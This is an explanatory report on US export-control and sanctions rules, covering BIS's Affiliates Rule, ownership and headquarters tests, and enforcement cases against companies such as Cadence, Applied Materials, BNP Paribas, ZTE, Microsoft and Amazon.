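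- It does not cover the affiliates of companies that appear only on certain other government lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out.
- A company it does cover can ask BIS for an exemption.

BIS also issued a temporary license, due to last 60 days, for many sales in allied countries and to joint ventures with American or allied partners.

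### How many companies it would add

Estimates of the rule's reach come mainly from firms that sell ownership data. WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would cover, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The 20,000 includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so fewer of them are potential customers for a seller. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary over the threshold, which suggests that a few large groups account for much of the total.

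Huawei is one of those groups. Berman and Chen, of the business publication The Wire China, report that it has 131 unlisted majority-owned subsidiaries, based on WireScreen's data. A few months earlier, The Wire China reported a total of more than 130 for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC combined, so Huawei's own number may be lower.

BIS expected only about 245 more license applications a year. Either most of the newly covered companies buy little from American suppliers, or BIS assumed that many suppliers would stop selling to them.

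### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The United States had announced the suspension on October 30, after trade talks with China. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The suspension applies to listed companies everywhere, so it also benefited the subsidiaries of Russian and Iranian firms on the Entity List.

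BIS suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, when it would return automatically. According to Kharon, Bessent signaled in September 2026 that the government would extend the suspension while it sought a broader deal with China. Days before the deadline, BIS moved the date to January 10, 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on November 24 China extended a partial suspension of its own controls on dual-use exports to the United States until January 27.

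In the meantime the old standard applies, but selling to an unlisted subsidiary can still be risky. BIS has said that a sale would probably breach the EAR if the subsidiary is acting as an agent, front or shell for its listed parent. A seller that knows its customer belongs to a listed group should therefore check that the goods will stay with that customer.

### Control

A control test is based on who runs a company, regardless of who owns its shares. In a few OFAC programs, such as Cuba's, a company can be blocked on this basis. In its other programs, control alone does not block a company. However, OFAC advises caution about companies that a blocked person controls without a majority stake, and it can add them to its list. A seller also may not deal with the blocked person through the company, for example by signing a contract with a blocked chief executive.

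Ownership percentages can be a poor guide to control. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that in China a 1 percent stake can give control in practice. Chinese state bodies hold small "golden shares" in units of several technology companies, including one of ByteDance's, which can come with a board seat.

Control is a difficult test to apply because outsiders can rarely measure it and it has no clear limit. British sanctions cover companies that a sanctioned person controls as well as those they own. In a 2023 case about a Russian state-owned bank, the English Court of Appeal suggested that this might mean President Putin controls every company in Russia. Weeks later, a High Court judge took a narrower view, holding that Putin did not control a company merely because he could take control of it if he chose to. In the meantime, banks and exporters had to work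 out which Russian companies they could deal with.

### Headquarters

BIS uses the headquarters test for advanced AI chips and for its new rule on overseas data centers. The test depends only on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on whether either is on a list. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, for example, but China's Geely owns most of it, so selling it advanced AI chips requires a license even if neither company is accused of wrongdoing.

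The headquarters test covers far more companies than the Entity List does, which is why BIS uses it for one narrow class of products. It would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because it would make every Chinese-owned hotel and car factory in the world a suspect customer. A company can avoid the test by moving its headquarters or changing its parent. The test also works poorly when the owner is an individual. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a Singapore company, that company may have no parent company whose headquarters could be checked.

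The tests can give different answers for the same customer:

| Test | Where the US uses it | Customer if A owns 60% of the holding company | Customer if A owns 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by name | Entity List, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended | Not restricted unless BIS names it | Same |
| 50 percent ownership | OFAC's list; Entity List if the Affiliates Rule returns | Restricted if A is on the list | Not restricted, but a warning sign |
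| Control | Cuba sanctions and a few other programs | Probably covered, because A directs 55% of the votes | Depends on who runs it |
| Headquarters | Advanced AI chips | Probably covered, because A is in China | Unclear, because nobody has a majority |

### Getting out from under a test

The simplest way to escape an ownership rule is to sell shares until restricted owners together hold less than half. This can be legitimate, and OFAC sometimes wants it. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on the Russian energy group En+ after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. As part of the agreement, OFAC also limited how many shares Deripaska could vote and required a majority of independent directors on the board.

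A company that OFAC hasn't named needs no such agreement if it drops below the threshold on its own. If A sold 6 percent of the Singapore customer to a friendly investor, its side's total would fall from 55 to 49 percent, and the customer would no longer be blocked. A might keep the same managers and the same influence over them. It could also pass shares to the founder's brother, or to a trust whose beneficiaries the seller cannot identify. OFAC tells companies to check that a divestment was not a sham, but a seller abroad often sees only a new name in a register, and in some places not even that. The British Virgin Islands, for example, does not publish a general register of company shareholders.

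Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company belongs to a restricted group. According to Thairath, it began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which sold it in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. That November, her company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became chief executive. By late 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

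Public accounts still differ on who owns or controls the company. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Huang, also known as Alice Huang, as its controlling shareholder, three years after the reported sale to Tan. A 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton describes 7Road as government-owned, which would matter in assessing Chinese state influence.

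Under today's headquarters test, a seller would have needed a license to supply Megaspeed with AI chips while 7Road owned it. After the sale to Tan, its ultimate parent was Singaporean on paper, so the need for a license would depend on whether the sale was genuine. The Affiliates Rule would have covered Megaspeed only if listed parties had owned at least half of it.

None of this establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. In December 2025 the company said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reported that by the time of its listing, the company said it was investigating whether it had complied with the controls.

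### Should restrictions pass down automatically?

The main argument for an automatic ownership rule is speed. A listed company can register a new subsidiary in days, while BIS may need months to discover it and agree to list it. Under an automatic rule, the subsidiary is restricted from the day it is created. Companies that trade abroad should already be checking ownership to comply with OFAC's rule, which is why BIS chose the same threshold. Egan and colleagues report that the Affiliates Rule has broad support from both parties in Congress.

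An automatic rule also spares officials from deciding on each subsidiary, so they have fewer chances to delay a listing for diplomatic reasons. But the government can bargain away the whole rule at once. In 2025 a single concession to China freed every subsidiary that the rule had covered six weeks earlier.

Opponents mostly object to the burden on legitimate trade. Sellers can no longer rely on the government's combined list of restricted parties alone, and ownership data is poor for private companies in many countries. BIS admits this but still places the risk on the seller. A large American manufacturer can buy a database and hire analysts, but a small distributor of machine parts in Turkey may have no realistic way to trace a customer's shareholders through three holding companies. The rule still applies to that distributor if it resells American items.

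Sellers may respond by refusing customers they could legally supply. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that this chilling effect could be substantial. It would affect even Chinese companies with no listed owner, because checking them costs more than the sale is worth. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious" and warned that it would damage global supply chains, according to The Sun Malaysia.

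Companies can evade a 50 percent rule as well as a list of names. A trade lawyer quoted in the same report expected listed companies to restructure and the "game of whack-a-mole" to continue. That is a fair objection to the claim that the rule closes the gap, but a weak reason to prefer a list. A company can get around a list just by registering a new subsidiary, whereas to get around a 50 percent rule it has to give up more than half of the subsidiary's shares, or find someone it trusts to hold them and risk that person keeping the shares and the profits.

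A lower threshold, such as 25 percent, would make evasion even harder. It would also cover many companies that the listed shareholder does not control, and sellers would have to trace smaller stakes, which are harder to find. In 2025, BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. When it extended the suspension in November 2026, it said it would consider those comments in future rulemaking.

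## How have subsidiaries and suppliers been punished?

Most American enforcement against multinationals ends in a settlement, in which the company agrees to pay and the agency publishes a notice setting out what it thinks the company did. Few of these cases reach a judge, so the notices show how OFAC and BIS read their own rules, but not whether a court would agree. For the same reason, OFAC calls the conduct "apparent violations" in its notices.

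### Subsidiaries that sold to Iran

Three settlements in 2019 and 2020 were based on section 560.215, the Iran rule for foreign subsidiaries. In each case, the parent had told its subsidiary not to do business in Iran, but local managers sold there anyway and hid the sales.

Kollmorgen, a Virginia company, took control of the Turkish firm Elsim in early 2013. Its outside lawyers and auditors had already found that Elsim had Iranian customers, so Kollmorgen blocked those accounts. It also trained Elsim's staff in person, made customers agree not to resell to Iran, and required Elsim's senior managers to certify every quarter that Elsim was sending nothing there. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for February 7, 2019* (2019), the managers signed false certificates for two years while sending technicians to Iran to service machines. They threatened to fire employees who refused to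 go, and told those who went to record the trip as vacation. In October 2015 an employee reported them through Kollmorgen's ethics hotline. Elsim's managers tried to delete the evidence, but Kollmorgen investigated, disclosed everything to OFAC and fired the managers responsible.

Kollmorgen paid $13,381 for six transactions worth $14,867. It also made Elsim get approval from an officer outside Turkey for every foreign service trip. OFAC sanctioned Evren Kayakiran, the manager it held mainly responsible. It had never done so before while settling a company's case, according to FreightWaves' *Turkish man directed subsidiary to violate sanctions*.

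Stanley Black & Decker, the American toolmaker, bought 60 percent of the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Guoqiang Tools (GQ) in May 2013. It knew that GQ exported to Iran and required it to stop as a condition of the deal. GQ's senior managers agreed in writing, but by the end of June GQ was shipping to Iran again. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 27, 2019* (2019) describes 23 shipments of power tools and parts, worth $3.2 million, that GQ sent through six trading companies in China and the United Arab Emirates. GQ's employees created bills of lading that listed false ports and asked customers not to write "Iran" on documents.

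Stanley had trained GQ's export sales manager in one telephone session and asked her to train her team, but it never audited GQ to check that the sales had stopped. When Stanley learned of possible violations, it halted all of GQ's exports, hired outside investigators and reported the matter to OFAC. It paid $1,869,144 and promised to conduct regular audits and risk assessments at GQ and to certify compliance every year for five years, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Raises the Compliance Bar* (2019).

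Iscar Turkey, which sells cutting tools, belonged to Berkshire Hathaway through a chain of wholly owned companies. Its general manager expected the West to lift sanctions on Iran eventually and wanted to be in the market when it did. In 2012 he found an Iranian distributor, and Iscar Turkey supplied it through two Turkish companies. OFAC (2020) counted 144 orders between December 2012 and January 2016. Employees used private email accounts, invented customer names and faked evidence of a compliance training session.

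Several other Berkshire companies supplied goods for Iscar Turkey's orders and received emails that mentioned an Iranian address or customer, but only one objected. In January 2016 Berkshire received an anonymous tip. That May, Berkshire reported the sales to OFAC, replaced the people involved and strengthened its controls on foreign subsidiaries. It paid $4,144,651 over sales worth $383,443.

Berkshire paid more than twice as much as Stanley, although Iscar Turkey had sold about an eighth as much. This is because OFAC's starting figure for a penalty depends on whether the company came forward and whether OFAC considers the case "egregious", its label for the most serious violations.

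| | Company reported itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the transactions, up to a cap | An amount from a fixed schedule |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

OFAC called both the Stanley and Berkshire cases egregious, so each company's penalty started at half the statutory maximum. The maximum for Stanley's 23 large shipments was $6.9 million. Berkshire's 144 orders averaged less than $2,700 each, but the flat maximum applied to each order, for a total of $36.8 million. OFAC then reduced the starting figures based on conduct, by 46 percent for Stanley and 77.5 percent for Berkshire.

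OFAC classed Kollmorgen's case as not egregious, so the penalty calculation started from $7,434, half the value of the goods and services. If OFAC had classed it as egregious, the starting figure would have been $750,000. Elsim's managers behaved about as badly as Iscar Turkey's, and in the same notice OFAC refers to Elsim's "egregious conduct". Kollmorgen's case differed because the parent had tried hard to prevent the sales. OFAC still charged it 80 percent more than the starting figure, so a parent can do nearly everything OFAC recommends and still be penalized.

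### Cadence and the customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its Shanghai subsidiary had been selling since 2002 to Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2015 BIS put the university on the Entity List for building supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work.

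Cadence's products were subject to the EAR, so any sale to the university needed a license, and BIS only had to show that Cadence knew who the customer was or had reason to know. The evidence in BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) runs to several pages:

- In May 2015 an employee in China warned colleagues by email to call the customer CSCC, or else use the university's name in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".
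- The customer's address in Cadence's database did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus.
- Cadence wrote letters inviting "CSCC" engineers to training courses abroad, addressed them to the university and stated that the university would pay.
- Cadence's technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one described the site as a "military based campus".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes Chinese staff who concealed the identity of a customer, CSCC, from compliance staff elsewhere, and whose commissions depended on meeting sales quotas. But people well outside the Shanghai office knew some of the facts. In 2017 the vice president for Asia told a senior vice president that CSCC was the design arm of the maker of TianHe, the supercomputer that had put the university on the Entity List.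 The senior vice president replied "Cool," and then "Let's sign them up." In 2020 a credit manager reported finding almost nothing about CSCC in any language or credit database, and Cadence made another $15.6 million of exports to it after that.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers prompted them to check more thoroughly. They froze the account, but Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with CSCC and that one Cadence employee called "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped doing business with it the following month, shortly before BIS listed Phytium too. The transfers broke a separate rule against dealing in items known to have been exported illegally.

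BIS counted 61 violations by Cadence. The sales and loans to CSCC were worth $45.3 million. The remaining charges included downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron. Cadence had closed these companies' accounts when BIS listed them, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software. Most of the downloads were useless without a license key, which Cadence withheld, but BIS still counted them as exports.

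Cadence did not report itself to the Justice Department. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy and got only part of the usual credit for cooperating, because it had not been forthcoming with some communications and some staff in China. The Justice Department set penalties of nearly $118 million, and BIS set penalties of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, which reduced the total to $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). BIS also ordered two audits covering, among other things, how the parent supervises its Chinese subsidiary.

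### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

Applied Materials, a California company that is one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, hid much less. Its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, builds ion implanters, which drive charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, founded in 2000, had been a customer from the start. On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular item or customer. The letter covered implanters for SMIC, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

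Applied had seen this coming. From that spring, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), it had been discussing a "dual-build" process for customers that might face restrictions:

1. The Massachusetts factory partly built a machine after SMIC ordered it.
2. It shipped the unfinished modules to Applied's South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
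3. Workers in Korea finished and tested the modules, and the subsidiary sent them on to SMIC.

The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. Meanwhile, Applied kept seeking BIS licenses to ship from Massachusetts.

Applied's trade compliance staff had concluded, based mainly on the hours of labor done in Korea, that work there "substantially transformed" the machines and made them Korean. Customs officials use substantial transformation to decide where a product comes from, and OFAC's Iran rules include it too, but it does not appear in the EAR. BIS held that a machine whose production begins in the United States remains American if workers abroad finish it with parts that also came from the United States. Since the machines were not foreign-made, the de minimis rule did not apply.

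BIS accepted that Applied had misunderstood the law, but this did not help the company because the charges, unlike those against Cadence, did not depend on what it knew. BIS counted 56 violations involving $126.25 million of equipment and imposed the statutory maximum penalty of twice that value, $252.5 million. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that agencies seldom impose the maximum, because most settlements include discounts. BIS (2026) announced that the employees and executives responsible have left the company. It also ordered two audits of Applied's shipments to China and imposed a suspended export ban, which it can activate if Applied misses a payment or an audit. BIS has not explained what first led its Boston office and the FBI to investigate.

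It is unclear whether the maximum penalty is enough to deter violations. Applied feared that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so its penalty came to less than three months of the business it was trying to protect, and about 1 percent of its 2022 revenue. But the penalty was also twice the sales price of the machines, far more than Applied can have earned on them.

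After these shipments, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment for SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*. The rule could now also restrict a company that tries the same thing with a machine that really is foreign.

Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) describes a smaller case, a $1.7 million penalty against Coastal, which had sold to two SMIC units. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal compliance procedures or did not know that it needed a license. BIS suspended the whole penalty for a year because Coastal could not afford it, and required training and an internal audit. Applied did have a compliance department, which had sought more than 1,100 licenses but got the law wrong.

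### Foreign companies that paid in dollars

For a long time, the foreign companies that OFAC penalized for causing violations of US sanctions were mainly banks. In 2017 it penalized CSE TransTel, a Singapore company that installed telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran, on the same ground.

TransTel paid its suppliers from a dollar account at a bank in Singapore. Each payment passed through the United States, so an American bank unknowingly provided a service to Iran. TransTel made these payments even though its managing director and the head of its parent company, CSE Global, had promised the Singapore bank in writing in April 2012 not to route any Iranian business through it. The transfers began less than two months later, and none of them mentioned Iran. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017), TransTel made 104 transfers worth $11.1 million.

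TransTel had not reported itself, and OFAC considered the case egregious, so the penalty calculation started at the statutory maximum of $38.2 million. Self-reporting would have halved that starting figure. TransTel paid $12 million. In *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies*, the law firm partners Gonzalez, Gertzman and colleagues (2017) saw the case as a new step because it penalized foreign companies for making dollar payments.

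OFAC has since used the same reasoning for goods. The Berlin company Aiotec paid $14.55 million for conspiring to cause an American company to sell Iran a plastics plant located in Australia. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Aiotec treats the scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, as a single violation.

The French bank BNP Paribas is by far the largest case of this type. For years it moved money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff left sanctioned names out of payment messages or replaced them with the bank's own name or a code word. For Sudan it used what its employees called satellite banks, Arab banks whose accounts existed only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. A senior compliance officer warned colleagues at the Geneva subsidiary about this in August 2005, but the payments continued. The bank was still handling Iranian business in 2012, nearly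 two years after it opened an internal investigation and promised to cooperate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

In 2014 BNP pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to penalties of $8.97 billion, slightly more than the $8.8 billion it had moved. It had to part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer. New York's financial regulator suspended its dollar clearing for a year in the business lines involved. The regulator also added two years to the term of an independent monitor, a person or firm that the bank pays to check its compliance and report to the government. For a global bank, the suspension may have been more alarming than the penalties, since clients who need dollars can go elsewhere.

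OFAC's own share was $963.6 million, and the maximum penalty it could impose depended heavily on the statute behind each sanctions program. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for June 30, 2014* (2014) lists 318 Iranian transfers worth $1.18 billion, with a maximum penalty of $2.38 billion, and 909 Cuban transfers worth $689 million, with a maximum of $59 million. The maximum for the Iranian transfers, under IEEPA, rose with their value, while the maximum for the Cuban transfers, under the Trading with the Enemy Act, worked out to a flat $65,000 each.

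### Foreign-made goods for Huawei

Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over alleged violations of the foreign direct product rule. It made its drives in Asia, and BIS alleged that it used US-controlled equipment, including testing machines. Under the Huawei version of the rule, which BIS tightened in August 2020, that made the drives subject to the EAR. Seagate read the rule differently. It said publicly that it would keep selling to Huawei, although its two competitors had stopped, and signed a long-term supply agreement. It shipped about 7.4 million drives to Huawei over the next year. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story, puts their value at over $1.1 billion.

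Republican staff on a Senate committee had already published a report on those sales in October 2021, so regulators did not have to uncover them. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal, but it settled. It is paying the penalty in quarterly installments over five years, and the settlement also includes audits and a suspended export ban.

In June 2026 BIS applied the Huawei restrictions to a German company, the engineering group Robert Bosch. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei or its affiliates about $72.4 million of goods made outside the US between September 2020 and September 2024 (BIS, 2026). The goods included micro-electromechanical systems, tiny components that serve as motion and pressure sensors in phones. Bosch's penalty was about half the value of its sales, compared with about a quarter for Seagate and twice the value for Applied.

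The case that could be the largest of this kind is unresolved, and no BIS penalty had become public by early December 2026. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. Under the Huawei rule, the chips were subject to the EAR if TSMC knew or should have known where they were going, which is hard to prove because Huawei never placed the order.

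Under a November 2026 BIS rule, chip factories can no longer rely on the customer's own description of how powerful a chip will be. TSMC responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026). The pause reportedly affects chips made with processes about ten years old, for products such as phones, televisions and cars.

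### ZTE and the denial order

BIS's heaviest sanction is a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR. Other companies may not supply it with such items or service the ones it has. BIS usually suspends the order and keeps it as a threat, but it once enforced one against a large company, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE.

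ZTE bought American components, built them into network equipment and sold the equipment to Iran through intermediary companies. Reuters exposed some of this business in 2012. ZTE then resumed the sales while it was under investigation, and hid them from the lawyers and accountants it had hired to review its business with Iran. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties totaling $1.19 billion from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments, with $300 million suspended. It also accepted an outside monitor and a seven-year denial order, which was suspended too.

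ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined 35 employees for their part in the scheme, but in 2018 it admitted that it had neither reprimanded them nor cut their bonuses. That April BIS activated the denial order. ZTE had survived paying $892 million the year before, but within weeks of the order it announced that its main operations had stopped, because its phones and network equipment depended on American chips and software.

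President Trump, then in trade talks with China, said publicly that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Under a second settlement that June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior leadership, and accepted a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July. A denial order works because it can destroy a company, which also makes it a diplomatic matter when the company is large and Chinese. Activating one against Applied would be almost as awkward, because Applied has tens of thousands of employees and makes machines that American chip factories need.

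### Old customers, local managers and parents who pay

These figures are for the main cases except ZTE, whose penalties also covered obstruction and false statements. The ratio compares what the company paid with the value of the sales or transfers at issue.

| Company | Value at issue | Paid | Ratio | Years from first violation to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollmorgen | $14,867 | $13,381 | 0.9 | 6 |
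| Stanley Black & Decker | $3.2 million | $1.9 million | 0.6 | 6 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | $383,443 | $4.1 million | 10.8 | 8 |
| CSE TransTel | $11.1 million | $12.0 million | 1.1 | 5 |
| BNP Paribas | $8.8 billion | $8.97 billion | 1.0 | 9 |
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 | 3 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 | 10 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | 5 |
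| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36 million | 0.5 | 6 |

Most of the American companies got into trouble over a customer that they, or a company they had bought, already had. Elsim and GQ were selling to Iranian customers when Americans bought them. Similarly, CWT, a Dutch travel company, kept arranging trips to Cuba after it came under American majority ownership, and it paid OFAC $5,990,490 in 2014. Cadence and Applied each had a customer that was not off limits when the relationship began. Iscar Turkey is the exception, since its manager went looking for an Iranian distributor. When a new rule covers an existing customer, the sales team that has to give up that customer has targets to meet and often a contract with years to run.

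In the Iran cases and at Cadence, people close to the customer hid the facts from compliance staff. The usual remedies, such as training, written policies and signed certificates, depend on the honesty of the managers who are hiding the sales. At Elsim these all failed, but the hotline worked because it let a junior employee bypass the managers. At Applied and Seagate, by contrast, senior people openly chose to make the sales because they misread the rules, so more supervision of subsidiaries would not have helped.

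The parent usually pays the fine, even when its own staff did nothing wrong, as with Kollmorgen. This gives it a reason to watch its subsidiaries, but shareholders bear the loss, while the manager who arranged the sales loses a job at worst. OFAC tried to change that with its action against Kayakiran. American prosecutors are also charging individuals over AI chips. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) reported seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations.

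Self-disclosure halves the starting figure for the penalty in an egregious OFAC case. With the same later discount, Berkshire would have paid about $8.3 million if it had kept quiet and OFAC had found out anyway. But a company that expects nobody to find out also expects to pay nothing if it stays silent. The credit is therefore worth most to a company that already fears exposure, and Berkshire and Kollmorgen both reported themselves after an insider had spoken up.

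### The cases that nobody found

The record includes only violations that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how common violations are or what share of them the agencies catch. It also overrepresents violations that are easy to notice. In the Kollmorgen and Berkshire cases, insiders were willing to speak and had an American parent to speak to. TechInsights found TSMC's chip because Huawei sold the processor and a laboratory could buy one. A trading company in Dubai with six employees, no American owner and no ethics hotline could supply Iran for ten years and then close without appearing in OFAC's notices.

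The authorities do find some cases themselves. The Commerce Department says its own monitoring led it to investigate Megaspeed, the Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. By then Megaspeed had been buying chips for about two years.

The record also lags behind the violations. The settlements came three to ten years after the first violation, and the quickest, Seagate's, concerned sales that the company had announced. The cases published in 2026 therefore mostly describe conduct from around 2020 to 2022. Most violations that began in 2025, under newer rules on AI chips, would not have surfaced yet, so a short list of cases about them is very weak evidence of how common they are.

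Totals are also a poor guide to trends, because one case can dominate a year. OFAC recorded 23 penalties in 2014, totaling $1.2 billion, and BNP accounted for 80 percent of that. In their November statement, the Commerce and Justice departments claimed that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They gave no breakdown, and the figure is hard to reconcile with total penalties. Seagate's $300 million penalty came under Biden, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, but the Cadence, Applied and Bosch settlements together come to less than half a billion. BIS also described Applied's penalty as the second-highest it had ever imposed, which is true only if one excludes ZTE.

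The record also omits companies that obeyed and cases that an agency closed privately with a warning letter, so it is impossible to say how well the penalties deter violations. As a rough calculation, a company that cares only about money would expect to gain from an illegal sale if the profit were larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its net profit on the drives, so a similar sale would be worth the risk unless the chance of getting caught was nearly one in two. At Applied's rate of twice the sales price, and with an assumed profit of 30 percent of that price, a 15 percent chance would be enough to deter the sale.

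Real companies also worry about legal fees, criminal charges and denial orders, so the true thresholds are lower. But nobody outside the companies, including the agencies, knows how many such sales go undetected.

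## How have sanctions on online services worked?

Officials enforcing export controls on goods can look for a crate, a shipping record or a chip inside a phone. An online service leaves much less to find, but its provider can cut a customer off at any login and usually has some record of where the customer seems to be. The provider may also have millions of customers, and can serve a sanctioned one for years without any employee noticing.

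OFAC settled four cases of this kind between 2020 and 2023, with Amazon, the German software company SAP, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In 2024 the Treasury also barred Americans from supplying certain business software services to anyone in Russia.

### Amazon: names and addresses

Amazon's screening software compared customers' details with lists of blocked people and embargoed places, but it missed customers who had hidden nothing. According to OFAC (2020), one gave an address in "Yalta, Krimea", and the software did not recognize the city or the spelling. It also let through orders for Iran's embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases it missed people on OFAC's list whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

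Amazon's orders ran from 2011 to 2018. Most were for cheap retail goods, and together they came to about $269,000. Amazon reported the violations itself and paid half that amount, $134,523. The statutory maximum, calculated at a flat rate per violation, was $1.04 billion.

Amazon then built its own screening lists, hired more compliance staff and automated its records of which IP addresses belong to sanctioned places. An IP address identifies a device's internet connection, and a website can use it to estimate the user's location.

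### Microsoft: customers behind resellers

Microsoft often did not know who its customers were. Its sales in Russia commonly went through four steps:

1. Its subsidiary Microsoft Russia found a customer and helped negotiate a bulk purchase.
2. A reseller agreed the final price, signed the contract and collected the money.
3. Another subsidiary, Microsoft Ireland, billed the reseller once a year.
4. The customer downloaded the software and activated it with a product key, partly through servers in the United States.

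The last step meant that Microsoft was exporting a service from the United States, even though a Russian reseller had made the sale. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, worth $12.1 million. All but 87 fell under the sanctions on Russia and Crimea, and more than 100 blocked parties benefited.

In some sales programs, resellers did not give Microsoft full information about the final customer, and Microsoft did not get it elsewhere. Even when Microsoft had a name, its checks could still fail. It did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers it kept in separate databases. Its checks missed unlisted companies owned by parties that OFAC had blocked, as well as names written in Cyrillic or Chinese. Microsoft was also slow to recheck existing customers when OFAC added names to the list.

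Some Microsoft staff in Russia deliberately evaded the company's checks. After OFAC blocked the construction company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening rejected a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary. Microsoft Russia employees then placed orders for that subsidiary under a pseudonym. Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) reports that BIS brought a related case over seven occasions in 2016 and 2017 when Microsoft Russia's staff caused Microsoft Ireland to make such sales.

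Microsoft found the violations itself in a review of thousands of old transactions that needed more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers. It paid OFAC $2.98 million. BIS says it set a further penalty of $624,013 and credited $276,382 against it, bringing the total to about $3.3 million.

Microsoft closed the blocked customers' accounts and deactivated their license keys, which a maker of disk drives cannot do. It dropped some resellers and began to screen customers continuously instead of once per sale. It also set up a team that can research ownership in 16 foreign languages. Microsoft Russia is now bankrupt, and its only remaining employee, its head, lives in the United States, according to CNews' *Главная российская «дочка» Microsoft не отвечает на запросы налоговой* (2026).

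### SAP: middlemen and cloud subsidiaries

In one of the two routes by which SAP's software reached Iran, resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold licenses to companies that passed the software on to Iranian users. SAP called these companies "pass-through entities", and some of its managers knew that they supplied Iranian users. OFAC (2021) found that SAP staff had traveled to Iran to win sales. American sanctions covered the German company's sales because the software was downloaded from servers in the United States.

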